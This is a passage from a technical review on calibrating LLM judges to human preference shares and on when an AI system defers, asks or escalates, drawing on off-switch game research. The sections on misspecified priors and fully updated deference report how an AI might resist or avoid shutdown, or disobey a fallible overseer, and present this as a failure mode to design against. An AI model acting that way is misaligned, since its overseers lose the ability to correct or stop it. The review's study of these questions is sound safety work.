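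The order of the responses also affects the probability. *Judging with Confidence* reports that when Qwen-2.5-7B stated its confidence, it named the same winner in both orders for only 50% of pairs. Its two probabilities for the same response differed by 0.35 on average. Averaging over both orders reduces this bias, but a judge that always favours the first response would then give 0.50, which looks like a prediction of an even split.

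### Rewarding the true share

Training a judge to state preference shares doesn't require several votes on each pair. Suppose the judge states a probability $q$ that a person prefers A, one person votes, and the judge receives a reward of $1 - (q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a vote for A and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the expected reward is

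$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] + (1-p)\big[1-q^2\big] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the judge's answer, and it is zero when $q = p$. If 80% of people prefer A, the expected reward is 0.84 for stating 0.80, 0.80 for stating 1, and 0.75 for stating 0.50. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true probability is always the unique best answer.

Some sensible-looking rewards lack this property. Suppose the reward is $1 - |q-y|$ and $y$ is 1 with probability 0.80. Stating 0.80 would earn 0.68 on average, while stating 1 would earn 0.80, so training would teach the judge to state certainty whenever it could predict the majority.

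Like a reward model, a judge trained on one vote per pair has to learn the vote share from similar pairs, and it won't if it memorizes individual votes. *Judging with Confidence* makes only one training pass over the single votes, which makes memorization less likely.

### Many single votes or fewer vote shares

The researchers compared two ways to spend about 50,000 votes. In one, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to write the resulting share, by ordinary imitation of example text. In the other, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning with the Brier reward. They applied both to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, small models from 2024, and tested them on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each:

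| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, ECE | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 0.1823 | 0.1846 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 0.1571 | 0.1693 |
| Share of 30 samples | 0.1217 | 0.1374 | 0.1840 | 0.2075 |
| Token probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 0.1775 | 0.2102 |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 0.1529 |
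| Trained on 5,000 vote shares | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 0.1341 |
| Trained on 50,000 single votes, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 0.1015 |

Training on single votes gave the lowest squared error for both models. On Gemma, it reduced the error of stated confidence by 39%. The variety of prompts seems to explain much of the advantage of single votes over vote shares. When the researchers used the Brier reward to train Qwen on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, the model did worse than with 50,000 single votes. Two votes per pair are more useful than one for testing predicted shares, but for training, a developer may do better to collect the second vote on a new pair.

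Temperature scaling, which only rescales the token probabilities, achieved much of the same improvement on Gemma and had a slightly lower ECE than the Brier-trained judge. However, this ECE is a poor guide to preference shares because the researchers dropped tied votes and scored each probability against the majority's choice, which makes correct shares look underconfident. With ten votes per pair, a judge that correctly stated a share of 0.80 would appear underconfident by 19 percentage points.

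With ten votes per pair, sampling error adds 0.016 to the expected squared error on an 80–20 split and 0.025 on an even one, so even a perfect judge would not score zero. This addition is the same for every method, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. It doesn't explain most of the error either, since subtracting the maximum of 0.025 from the best Gemma result still leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 23 percentage points.

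The improvement from training may also come mostly from picking the right winner more often, rather than from recognizing disagreement. Gemma's agreement with the majority rose from 78% with stated confidence to 87% after Brier training. If 90% of voters prefer A and the judge's probability for A rises from 0.15 to 0.85, the judge now picks the right winner and its squared error falls by 0.56. A reduction of that size on the extra 9% of pairs would account for the whole improvement. The researchers don't report how well the judge separates contested pairs from agreed ones, which they would need to measure to find out.

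### Simulated and human disagreement

Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes in this experiment, using a randomly assigned persona for each one. An "everyday user" cast 40% of the votes on average, and six other personas cast 10% each: a technical specialist, a safety advocate, an empathetic communicator, a champion of concision, a seeker of depth and an arts critic. If only the champion of concision prefers a short answer, that answer gets about 10% of the votes because the researchers gave this persona that weight. Doubling the weight would double the share even if people's preferences stayed the same.

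The experiment is still useful evidence for the training method, since the Brier reward would work the same way with human votes, but it doesn't show that the trained judge can predict where people disagree.

The researchers also tested their judges against human labels, but not against the share of people who preferred each response in a pair. On 1,000 pairs from the PandaLM dataset, Brier-trained Gemma matched the majority of three human experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which here give equal weight to wins for A, wins for B and ties, were nearly the same (0.622 and 0.618). In another test, users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, preferred the older of two Gemma versions 43% of the time. The judges' predictions ranged from 31% to 74%, and the closest was 37%. The trained judges came closer than the untrained ones, but an accurate average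 over 900 prompts could hide large errors on individual pairs. PandaLM's three votes per pair would have allowed a direct test of predicted shares.

Language-model judges can agree with one another about as much as people do and still agree much less with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 42 judges with human scores on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% as high as people's agreement with each other. Most of this gap closed on a criterion with a verifiable answer. Combining the judges didn't close the gap, because the ensemble moved towards the judges' consensus. A panel of judges could therefore split its votes about as often as people do, but on different items.

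Repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from different people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked 25 to 30 people how likely one event was to follow from another, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 210 everyday situations. They also asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each question 30 times. People's answers varied more than Gemini 3's on every item, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's. The models also tended to avoid the middle of the scale. The study measured judgments of likelihood rather than preferences, but it suggests that 30 runs of one model are a poor substitute for the votes of 30 people.

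A judge's verdicts may also match one group of people better than another. Jha ran three recent open-weight judges on MultiPref pairs where most crowdworkers preferred one response and most screened experts preferred the other. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with the crowdworkers on 46% of these pairs and with the experts on 34%, and the other two judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often. The presentation of the task affected their verdicts more than the choice of human group did. Still, a judge that predicts crowdworkers' votes well won't necessarily predict experts' votes well.

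### Picking winners on contested pairs

Developers more often ask a judge for a verdict than for a probability. If the judge can call a tie, the frequency of its ties is a crude sign of whether it notices disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave a standard judging prompt pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and counted how often the judge named a winner:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
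| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner 7 points less often on contested pairs, but only about 120 of the 500 test pairs were contested, so chance could explain the difference. The difference disappeared on the most strongly contested pairs. However, the judge named far fewer winners on the MultiPref pairs that people called ties. Single-score reward models in the same study had the same weakness on contested pairs.

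If three of four annotators prefer response A, the judge is right to pick A as the response most people prefer, but a developer can't tell from that verdict whether a quarter of people disagree. The judge's choices can also consistently favour one side of a dispute. On contested pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

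### Predicting human votes

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares two ways of using language models to predict how annotators will vote. The researchers either asked each model what proportion of annotators would choose a label, or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 preferences, hate speech and emotions in online posts. Asking for the proportion predicted disagreement better in more than 90% of the comparisons, but counting ten answers was usually better for predicting the majority's choice.

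Even the better method gave weak results on preferences. For 1,000 random HelpSteer2 pairs, the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of the votes averaged 0.14 when models answered immediately and 0.18 when they reasoned step by step. The best model reached 0.23. The true correlation is probably higher, because each pair had so few votes. But the average prediction was about 25 percentage points away from the observed share.

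The researchers also selected 200 HelpSteer2 pairs on which the minority cast between a third and half of the votes. A model that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points on each of them. The best language model was off by 18 points on average. Two small models trained on thousands of human vote shares were off by only 9 and 11 points, but probably because they stayed close to 50% on every pair, since their predicted variance barely correlated with the actual variance on the random pairs. The selection also makes the language models look worse than they are. A pair that really splits people 80–20 will sometimes get a 3–2 vote, and a correct prediction of 80% then counts as a 20-point error.

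Extended reasoning had mixed effects. The researchers compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which were trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On closely split items from all the datasets, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons, and making them think longer rarely helped. Yet the chat models improved when asked to reason step by step, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause of the weaker results. In a small sample of transcripts, the reasoning models tended to assume that every annotator would apply the instructions in the same objective way, while the chat models considered people with different backgrounds.

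Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable effect of reasoning in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, or which explanation fits a situation better, with 100 human answers to each. They measured the token probabilities of seven open reasoning models before and after reasoning. Reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a modest amount.

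Chen and colleagues then inserted one model's reasoning into another model. On one dataset, the source of the reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The model that received the reasoning explained 83% of the variation in that distance. The reasoning therefore mostly determined which answer got the highest probability, while the receiving model mostly determined how the remaining probability was divided.

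The two studies don't contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after reasoning, whereas the earlier study compared models with different training. A model can improve by reasoning and still predict disagreement less well than a chat model without that training. Neither study shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 would predict human preference shares.

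Training on human ratings is a more direct remedy. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) describes fine-tuning judges to match the distribution of annotators' ratings. Lyu, Do and Pergola (*Human-Residual Steering*, 2026) instead left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts the judge's internal representation at one layer. For ordered ratings, they used a proper scoring rule that penalizes a prediction more the further it is from the rating. With two categories, this rule is the same as the Brier score.

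They measured the distance between predicted and human distributions on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 0.83 is the maximum. For Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | Token probabilities | Temperature scaling | Best correction of the outputs | Trained add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | 0.542 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.432 |
| HelpSteer3 code preferences | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.546 |
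| Average of 14 benchmarks | 0.565 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.352 |

The add-on outperformed every other method that left the judge's weights unchanged, but its gains on the two preference datasets were smaller than average. Part of the remaining distance on HelpSteer2 is sampling error, because each response has only a few ratings. Part of the improvement may come from learning how raters use the scale in general, which wouldn't help a developer find the responses raters disagree about.

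*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for a current model. It used gpt-6-luna to simulate which of two answers a student with a given description would prefer, sampling four choices from each of four differently worded prompts. gpt-6-luna was less certain on comparisons that were also ambiguous for people, and its simulated choices reproduced how often two people would disagree. The larger models gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 matched the human choices about as often as gpt-6-luna did. However, the human choices were guesses by two of the paper's authors about what the students would want. Two people's guesses can show that some comparisons are hard to judge, but not what share of real students would prefer each answer.

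## When uncertainty about preferences is a reason to defer

When it is uncertain whether a person wants something, a system can act on its best guess, do nothing, or defer by asking first. Asking helps only if the person has information the system lacks, and if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than the inconvenience of asking. A probability from a reward model or a judge doesn't show whether either condition holds.

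### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) sets out the standard argument for deferring. An AI system is considering an action but doesn't know $U$, the action's value to a person. The system can take the action, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off.

A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ isn't negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. The system's best choice on its own is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, and

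$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never smaller than $U$ or 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the system gives some probability to both positive and negative values.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates how uncertainty about preferences can be a reason to defer, using an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for a user, Alice. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the estimate is instead spread evenly between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. An assistant that is more confident Alice would want the booking therefore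 still gains by asking, but only by 0.5.

The argument holds if the system aims only to benefit the person, she knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly, and asking her has no downside. Waiting can help only if her answer depends on $U$. If she approved at random with probability $q$, waiting would be worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the value of acting, and 0, the value of doing nothing.

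This last condition matters for reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes and approves an action worth $U$ with probability $\sigma(U/\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with doing nothing scored at zero. Suppose a single-score model gives an action a score of 1.39, and therefore an approval probability of 0.80. If we take the score literally, the action is certainly worth 1.39 and the 20% of refusals are mistakes, so acting is worth 1.39 and asking only 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. But the 0.80 could also reflect the model's missing knowledge, so that the action is worth 1.39 with probability 0.80 and −1.39 otherwise, and the person knows which. Asking is then better even though the approval probability is the same, because asking is still worth 1.11 while acting is worth only 0.83.

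Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with learned preferences. In each of 1,000 simulations, a system learned from 30 noisy choices by a simulated person and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A system that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred. Three systems that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though they approximated the distribution differently.

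### The cost of asking

Questions take up the user's time, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that the main result of the off-switch game requires free feedback. Suppose a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted one costs $L$, and asking costs $c$. If the probability that the user wants the action is $p$, the options are worth:

- acting: $p - (1-p)L$
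- asking, if the user answers correctly: $p - c$
- doing nothing: 0

Asking prevents an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. Acting is therefore better than asking when $(1-p)L < c$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With $L = 4$ and $c = 0.4$, the system should act without asking if the probability that the action is welcome is above the threshold of 0.9, and ask if it is between 0.4 and 0.9. Below 0.4, the system should do neither, because the action is too unlikely to be welcome for asking to be worthwhile.

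Now suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.80. It acts, for an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, when asking would have brought 0.4. If it instead assigns 0.80 when the true figure is 0.95, it asks and gets 0.55, when acting would have brought 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, a system did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the person, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

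Expected calibration error is a poor guide to these losses because it counts errors that don't change the decision. If a system estimates a probability of 0.60 when the true probability is 0.80, it loses nothing, because it would ask at either value. An error half that size causes a loss if the system estimates 0.95 and the true probability is 0.85, because it then acts for an expected payoff of 0.25 when asking would have yielded 0.45.

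Good calibration is not enough either. If users want 80% of proposed actions, a system that gives every action a 0.80 probability of being wanted is perfectly calibrated, but it always asks and gets 0.4 on average. A system that could tell wanted actions from unwanted ones would get 0.8 without asking.

A reward model can't supply $L$ or $c$, so the developer must decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a utility function learned from choices has no absolute scale, so they have to define the penalty for asking a question relative to the utility. If the loss from an unwanted action is 40 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.99. Checking a stated probability of 0.99 with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 400 cases at that level of confidence, and far more labels in total if the system is rarely so confident.

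### What each source of uncertainty calls for

The threshold rule assumes that the person who answers can settle the matter, but whether they can depends on why the system is uncertain. Suppose the probability is 0.80, with $L = 4$ and $c = 0.4$ as before.

If everyone shares a preference that the system doesn't know, anyone who knows it can give an answer that applies to every user. Asking one question on behalf of 100 users lowers each user's payoff by 0.004, so asking first is better at any probability up to 0.999. A developer can put such questions to well-informed annotators before releasing the system.

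If the request is ambiguous, only the user knows what they meant. Annotators may say "yes" 80% of the time whatever this user had in mind, and following one annotator's answer would then lose 0.4 and gain nothing. Even the user's answer may apply only to the present request, since people sometimes choose differently when asked again days later.

If people disagree, the right response depends on whom the action affects. The length of a private answer affects only its reader, so the system can ask her what length she prefers. It doesn't need to determine whether her request was ambiguous or her taste is unusual, since her reply resolves both.

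A default setting for all users is different, because one person's answer doesn't show what the others want. If an action gives 80% of people a gain of 1 and the other 20% a loss of 4, its average benefit is zero. Majority rule favours the action, a rule that protects the people with the most to lose forbids it, and a rule based on average benefit gives no reason to choose either way. More preference data can make the 80% estimate more precise, but it can't establish which rule to use. Someone with the authority has to decide whose answer counts. The off-switch game gives no guidance here because it has only one human player, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work.

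If two responses are nearly equal, the system can pick one without asking. Suppose the response the user prefers is worth 1 and the other 0.95. Choosing the one the user is more likely to prefer has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0.60 for asking. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar result for a person who can't tell two options apart. In their model, deferring is always the worse choice if the system already knows what the options are worth, though this is partly because the model penalizes indecisive answers.

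The table shows the expected value of each choice. It assumes that annotators know shared preferences but can only guess what an individual user wants:

| Why the probability is 0.80 | Act | Ask the user | Ask an annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares a preference that the system doesn't know | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The request is ambiguous | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| People disagree, and the action affects only the user | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
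| People disagree, and the action affects everyone | 0 | Just below 0 | Just below 0 |
| Two responses are nearly equal | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

(The fourth row gives the average per person in a large group, so one question costs each person almost nothing.)

A system that asks the user whenever the probability is below 0.9 is right to ask in the first three cases, but its question is useless in the other two. Sending uncertain cases to annotators helps only in the first case. Better calibration wouldn't help, because a probability of 0.80 can be perfectly calibrated in every row.

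Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is not enough to decide when to defer. A system that asks only when an ensemble's members disagree would ask in the first case but, given enough data, would not ask in the second and third, even though the user's answer is worth 0.40 there. The decision should also depend on who can answer the question, whom the action affects and how much harm a mistake would do.

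### Fallible overseers

People can misunderstand a question, misreport what they want or choose badly. Neth adds a small probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. When the hotel's value to her ranges from −10 to 90, booking without asking is better once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold depends heavily on how confident the assistant is. By the same calculation, when the value ranges from −40 to 60, asking remains better until the error rate reaches about 31%.

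The threshold rule changes in a similar way. If users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.90 to about 0.86, so the system should ask slightly less often. For a normally distributed estimate with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off. The gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

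where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. The first term is large if the system is uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on the action's value. The second is the expected loss if the person overrode the system's best guess at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task and a very unreliable overseer, so it shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

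In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that this problem extends to orders in general. A system that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. If that person sometimes makes mistakes, a system that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying.

The proof requires a correct model of the person, so Milli and colleagues also simulated systems with incorrect models. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the system disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the system was more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues recommend designing systems to err on the side of obedience for now.

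A missing feature is a form of the hidden context described earlier. For example, an admissions assistant without data on customers' incomes may treat requests for Pell Grant information as noise. The simulations used ten numerical features and a linear reward, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a reward model based on a language model.

An overseer can also be rational but poorly informed. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

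| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the user which code it had, she would approve only matching code, and the average would be 2. A request for approval should therefore include what the system knows about the action. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less under the best strategy.

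### Misspecified priors

In these models, the system starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the person might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in the prior can remove the system's incentive to defer. In the paper's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says. Half of those cases, or 5% of the total, result in a loss of 50, which makes the arrangement's expected value negative.

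Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty system can choose whether to obey it, because the system calculates that continuing is better. It does so even though it is uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Uncertainty leads to deference only if the possibilities the system considers include one in which the person is right to object.

Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error. If every member rewards excessive length, the members may give a long answer different scores and still all score it above a short one.

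Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The system obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model can account for the person's orders. If the model often can't, the system keeps obeying. Developers can similarly compare a reward model's predictions with users' choices before letting it act alone. But Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial, then always takes the bad action.

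Carey proposes making the system shut down on command regardless of its estimates, which raises the expected value in the example to 0.9. This works only if the system can't avoid the off switch, and Carey shows that a faulty system may have a reason to avoid it. He therefore recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a related approach in which separate safety rewards always take priority over the task reward.

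### After the system has learned enough

A system has less incentive to defer as it learns, because asking is less useful when it can already predict the answer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this makes uncertainty an unreliable safeguard for very capable AI. Suppose an AI can't tell which of two goals is right, and people are about to shut it down so they can pursue the right goal themselves. They would achieve 70% of what is possible, while the AI could achieve only 50% by compromising between the two goals. Shutdown is better than compromising, but the AI might achieve 90% by avoiding shutdown and observing people until it knows which goal is right. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain.

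Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail if the system has other ways to learn about the person's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on a system's sources of information as well as its calibration.

One reply is that a system no longer needs correction once it has learned what people want. If its prior includes the right goal and it learns correctly, resisting a mistaken shutdown would serve people's preferences. Arbital accepts that a prior certain to lead to the right values would largely solve the problem, but argues that nobody knows how to write one. The objection is therefore most serious when the prior is wrong, as in Carey's example. People outside the system also can't easily tell whether it has learned the right goal or has become confident in a wrong one.

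Overconfident reward models can cause a simpler version of this problem, even in an AI that doesn't plan to avoid shutdown. If an error in the labels or in the form of the model makes it assign a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.80, more data of the same kind will only narrow its uncertainty around 0.95. The system will then stop asking people, even though asking would be better. Optimization worsens this by selecting the actions whose value the model overestimates.

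A system can also stop deferring too early when its estimate of people's preferences is right. With enough votes, a Bayesian reward head can be nearly certain that people split evenly between two responses, so a system that asks only when the head's estimate is imprecise would stop asking about that pair. Arbital argues more generally that an AI averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve and then behaves as if it had a single fixed goal. A reward model trained on anonymous votes averages over lasting disagreements in much the same way.

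A developer can reduce this second problem by having the system decide whether to ask the user based on the probability that this particular user wants the action, rather than on how precisely the model has estimated an average. That probability can still be wrong, so a command to stop should take effect whatever the reward model predicts.

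## Systems that ask, abstain or escalate

Some systems use uncertainty to decide when to call a stronger judge, withhold a verdict or ask a question. Deferring uncertain cases has worked better than deferring the same number at random. But the uncertainty mostly concerns whether a model will make a mistake, and researchers have rarely checked whether it is also higher when people disagree.

### Sending hard comparisons to a stronger judge

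Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model with a slow judge. Their reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reads both responses together and outputs the reward margin directly. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, which also gives each comparison an uncertainty

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

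where $\phi$ is a list of features of the comparison, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the last layer's weights after training, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. Like the standard deviation from a Bayesian reward head, $u$ is small for comparisons that resemble the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. If it exceeds a threshold, the system asks DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which response is better.

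Xu and colleagues deliberately exclude human disagreement from this signal. They expect a stronger judge to help little when the variation comes from people's preferences, so the reward model still handles a pair that people disagree on if the training data contain many similar pairs.

The researchers tried several thresholds on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead reward models that rely on style. For each threshold, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge:

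| Threshold | Sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 1.45 | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s | 625 s |
| 1.40 | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 1.35 | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 1.30 | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
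| All sent | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

At a threshold of 1.30, choosing pairs by uncertainty adds 4.8 percentage points over random selection for the same number of judge calls. But the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. By interpolation, random selection would reach about 78.5% in the same amount of time, which reduces the advantage to 3.4 points. On RewardBench, where the judge is only 5 points more accurate than the reward model, the largest advantage for the same number of calls was 2.5 points.

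The signal finds many of the reward model's mistakes but misses others. At the same threshold, the judge was about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on the comparisons sent to the judge, and it would have been about 11 points more accurate on those the reward model kept.

Random selection is an easy baseline to beat. Both benchmarks label one response in each pair as correct, so the pairs with the smallest margins probably contain many mistakes. The main experiments don't test a plain margin threshold, so they can't show whether the Gaussian process is worth adding.

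Xu and colleagues then used the combination to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Without the judge, the policy won 28.1% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons to the judge during training raised the win rate to 29.8%, while sending about as many at random raised it to 28.5%. But sending a random 6.4% lowered it to 26.5%. Consulting a more accurate judge is unlikely to make training worse, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

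Escalation can also hide disagreement. The system converts the judge's choice into a probability close to 0 or 1, or 0.5 for a tie. If an unfamiliar pair also divides people, the policy gets a nearly certain signal favouring one response unless the judge chooses a tie. Xu and colleagues suggest that a future system could send the most uncertain pairs to human annotators instead.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

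In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let judges withhold a verdict. A small model, Mistral-7B, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

The developer chooses a target rate of agreement with people, $1-\alpha$, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing it. The method then sets the confidence threshold $\lambda$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

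$$P(\text{judge agrees with the human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The method finds the threshold using a calibration set of about 500 human-labeled pairs. It starts with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on the pairs above it. From this count, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the limit exceeds $\alpha$.

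Suppose a developer wants 90% agreement and accepts a 10% chance of missing that target ($\delta = 0.1$). If 200 calibration pairs are above the threshold and the judge is wrong on 10 of them, the upper limit on its error rate is about 7.6%, and the threshold can go lower. If the judge is wrong on 15, the observed error rate is 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%. This exceeds the 10% allowed, so the method rejects that threshold. With three judges, each gets a third of $\delta$, which keeps the total chance of missing the target below 10%.

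The proof requires the calibration pairs to be independent draws from the same distribution as the pairs the system will judge later. The guarantee no longer applies if developers train a new chatbot whose answers look different. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on the outputs of some chatbots and testing on the outputs of others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although at a target of 85% it judged 55% of pairs instead of 63%. All the conversations came from Chatbot Arena, so the test is weaker evidence about a change of users or topics.

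The guarantee also covers only the average over all judged pairs, so a judge could meet a 90% target while agreeing with people on every easy pair but only 60% of the hard ones.

How the guarantee accounts for disagreement depends on the labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, and the judge always picks that response. If each label is the majority vote of a very large panel, the judge matches every label and never needs to abstain. If each label is one random person's choice, the judge matches only 70% of them, so with a target of 85% it has to abstain on every pair. Single labels therefore force this kind of system to take disagreement into account, even though they are worse for measuring it. Jung and colleagues used majority labels for summaries of Reddit posts and single labels for Chatbot Arena.

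For a target of 85% on Chatbot Arena, they compared four methods over 1,000 random divisions of the data:

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a confidence threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

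A plain confidence threshold almost always fails here because the judge is overconfident. Abstaining at random would leave GPT-4's average agreement at about 78%, while the three judges averaged 85.8% on the pairs they judged.

The version of the method in the table asks each judge for five opinions and costs 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one opinion per judge, the method costs about a third less than GPT-4 and judges nearly as many pairs (60.9%) as the five-opinion version.

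### Whether the judge's doubts follow human disagreement

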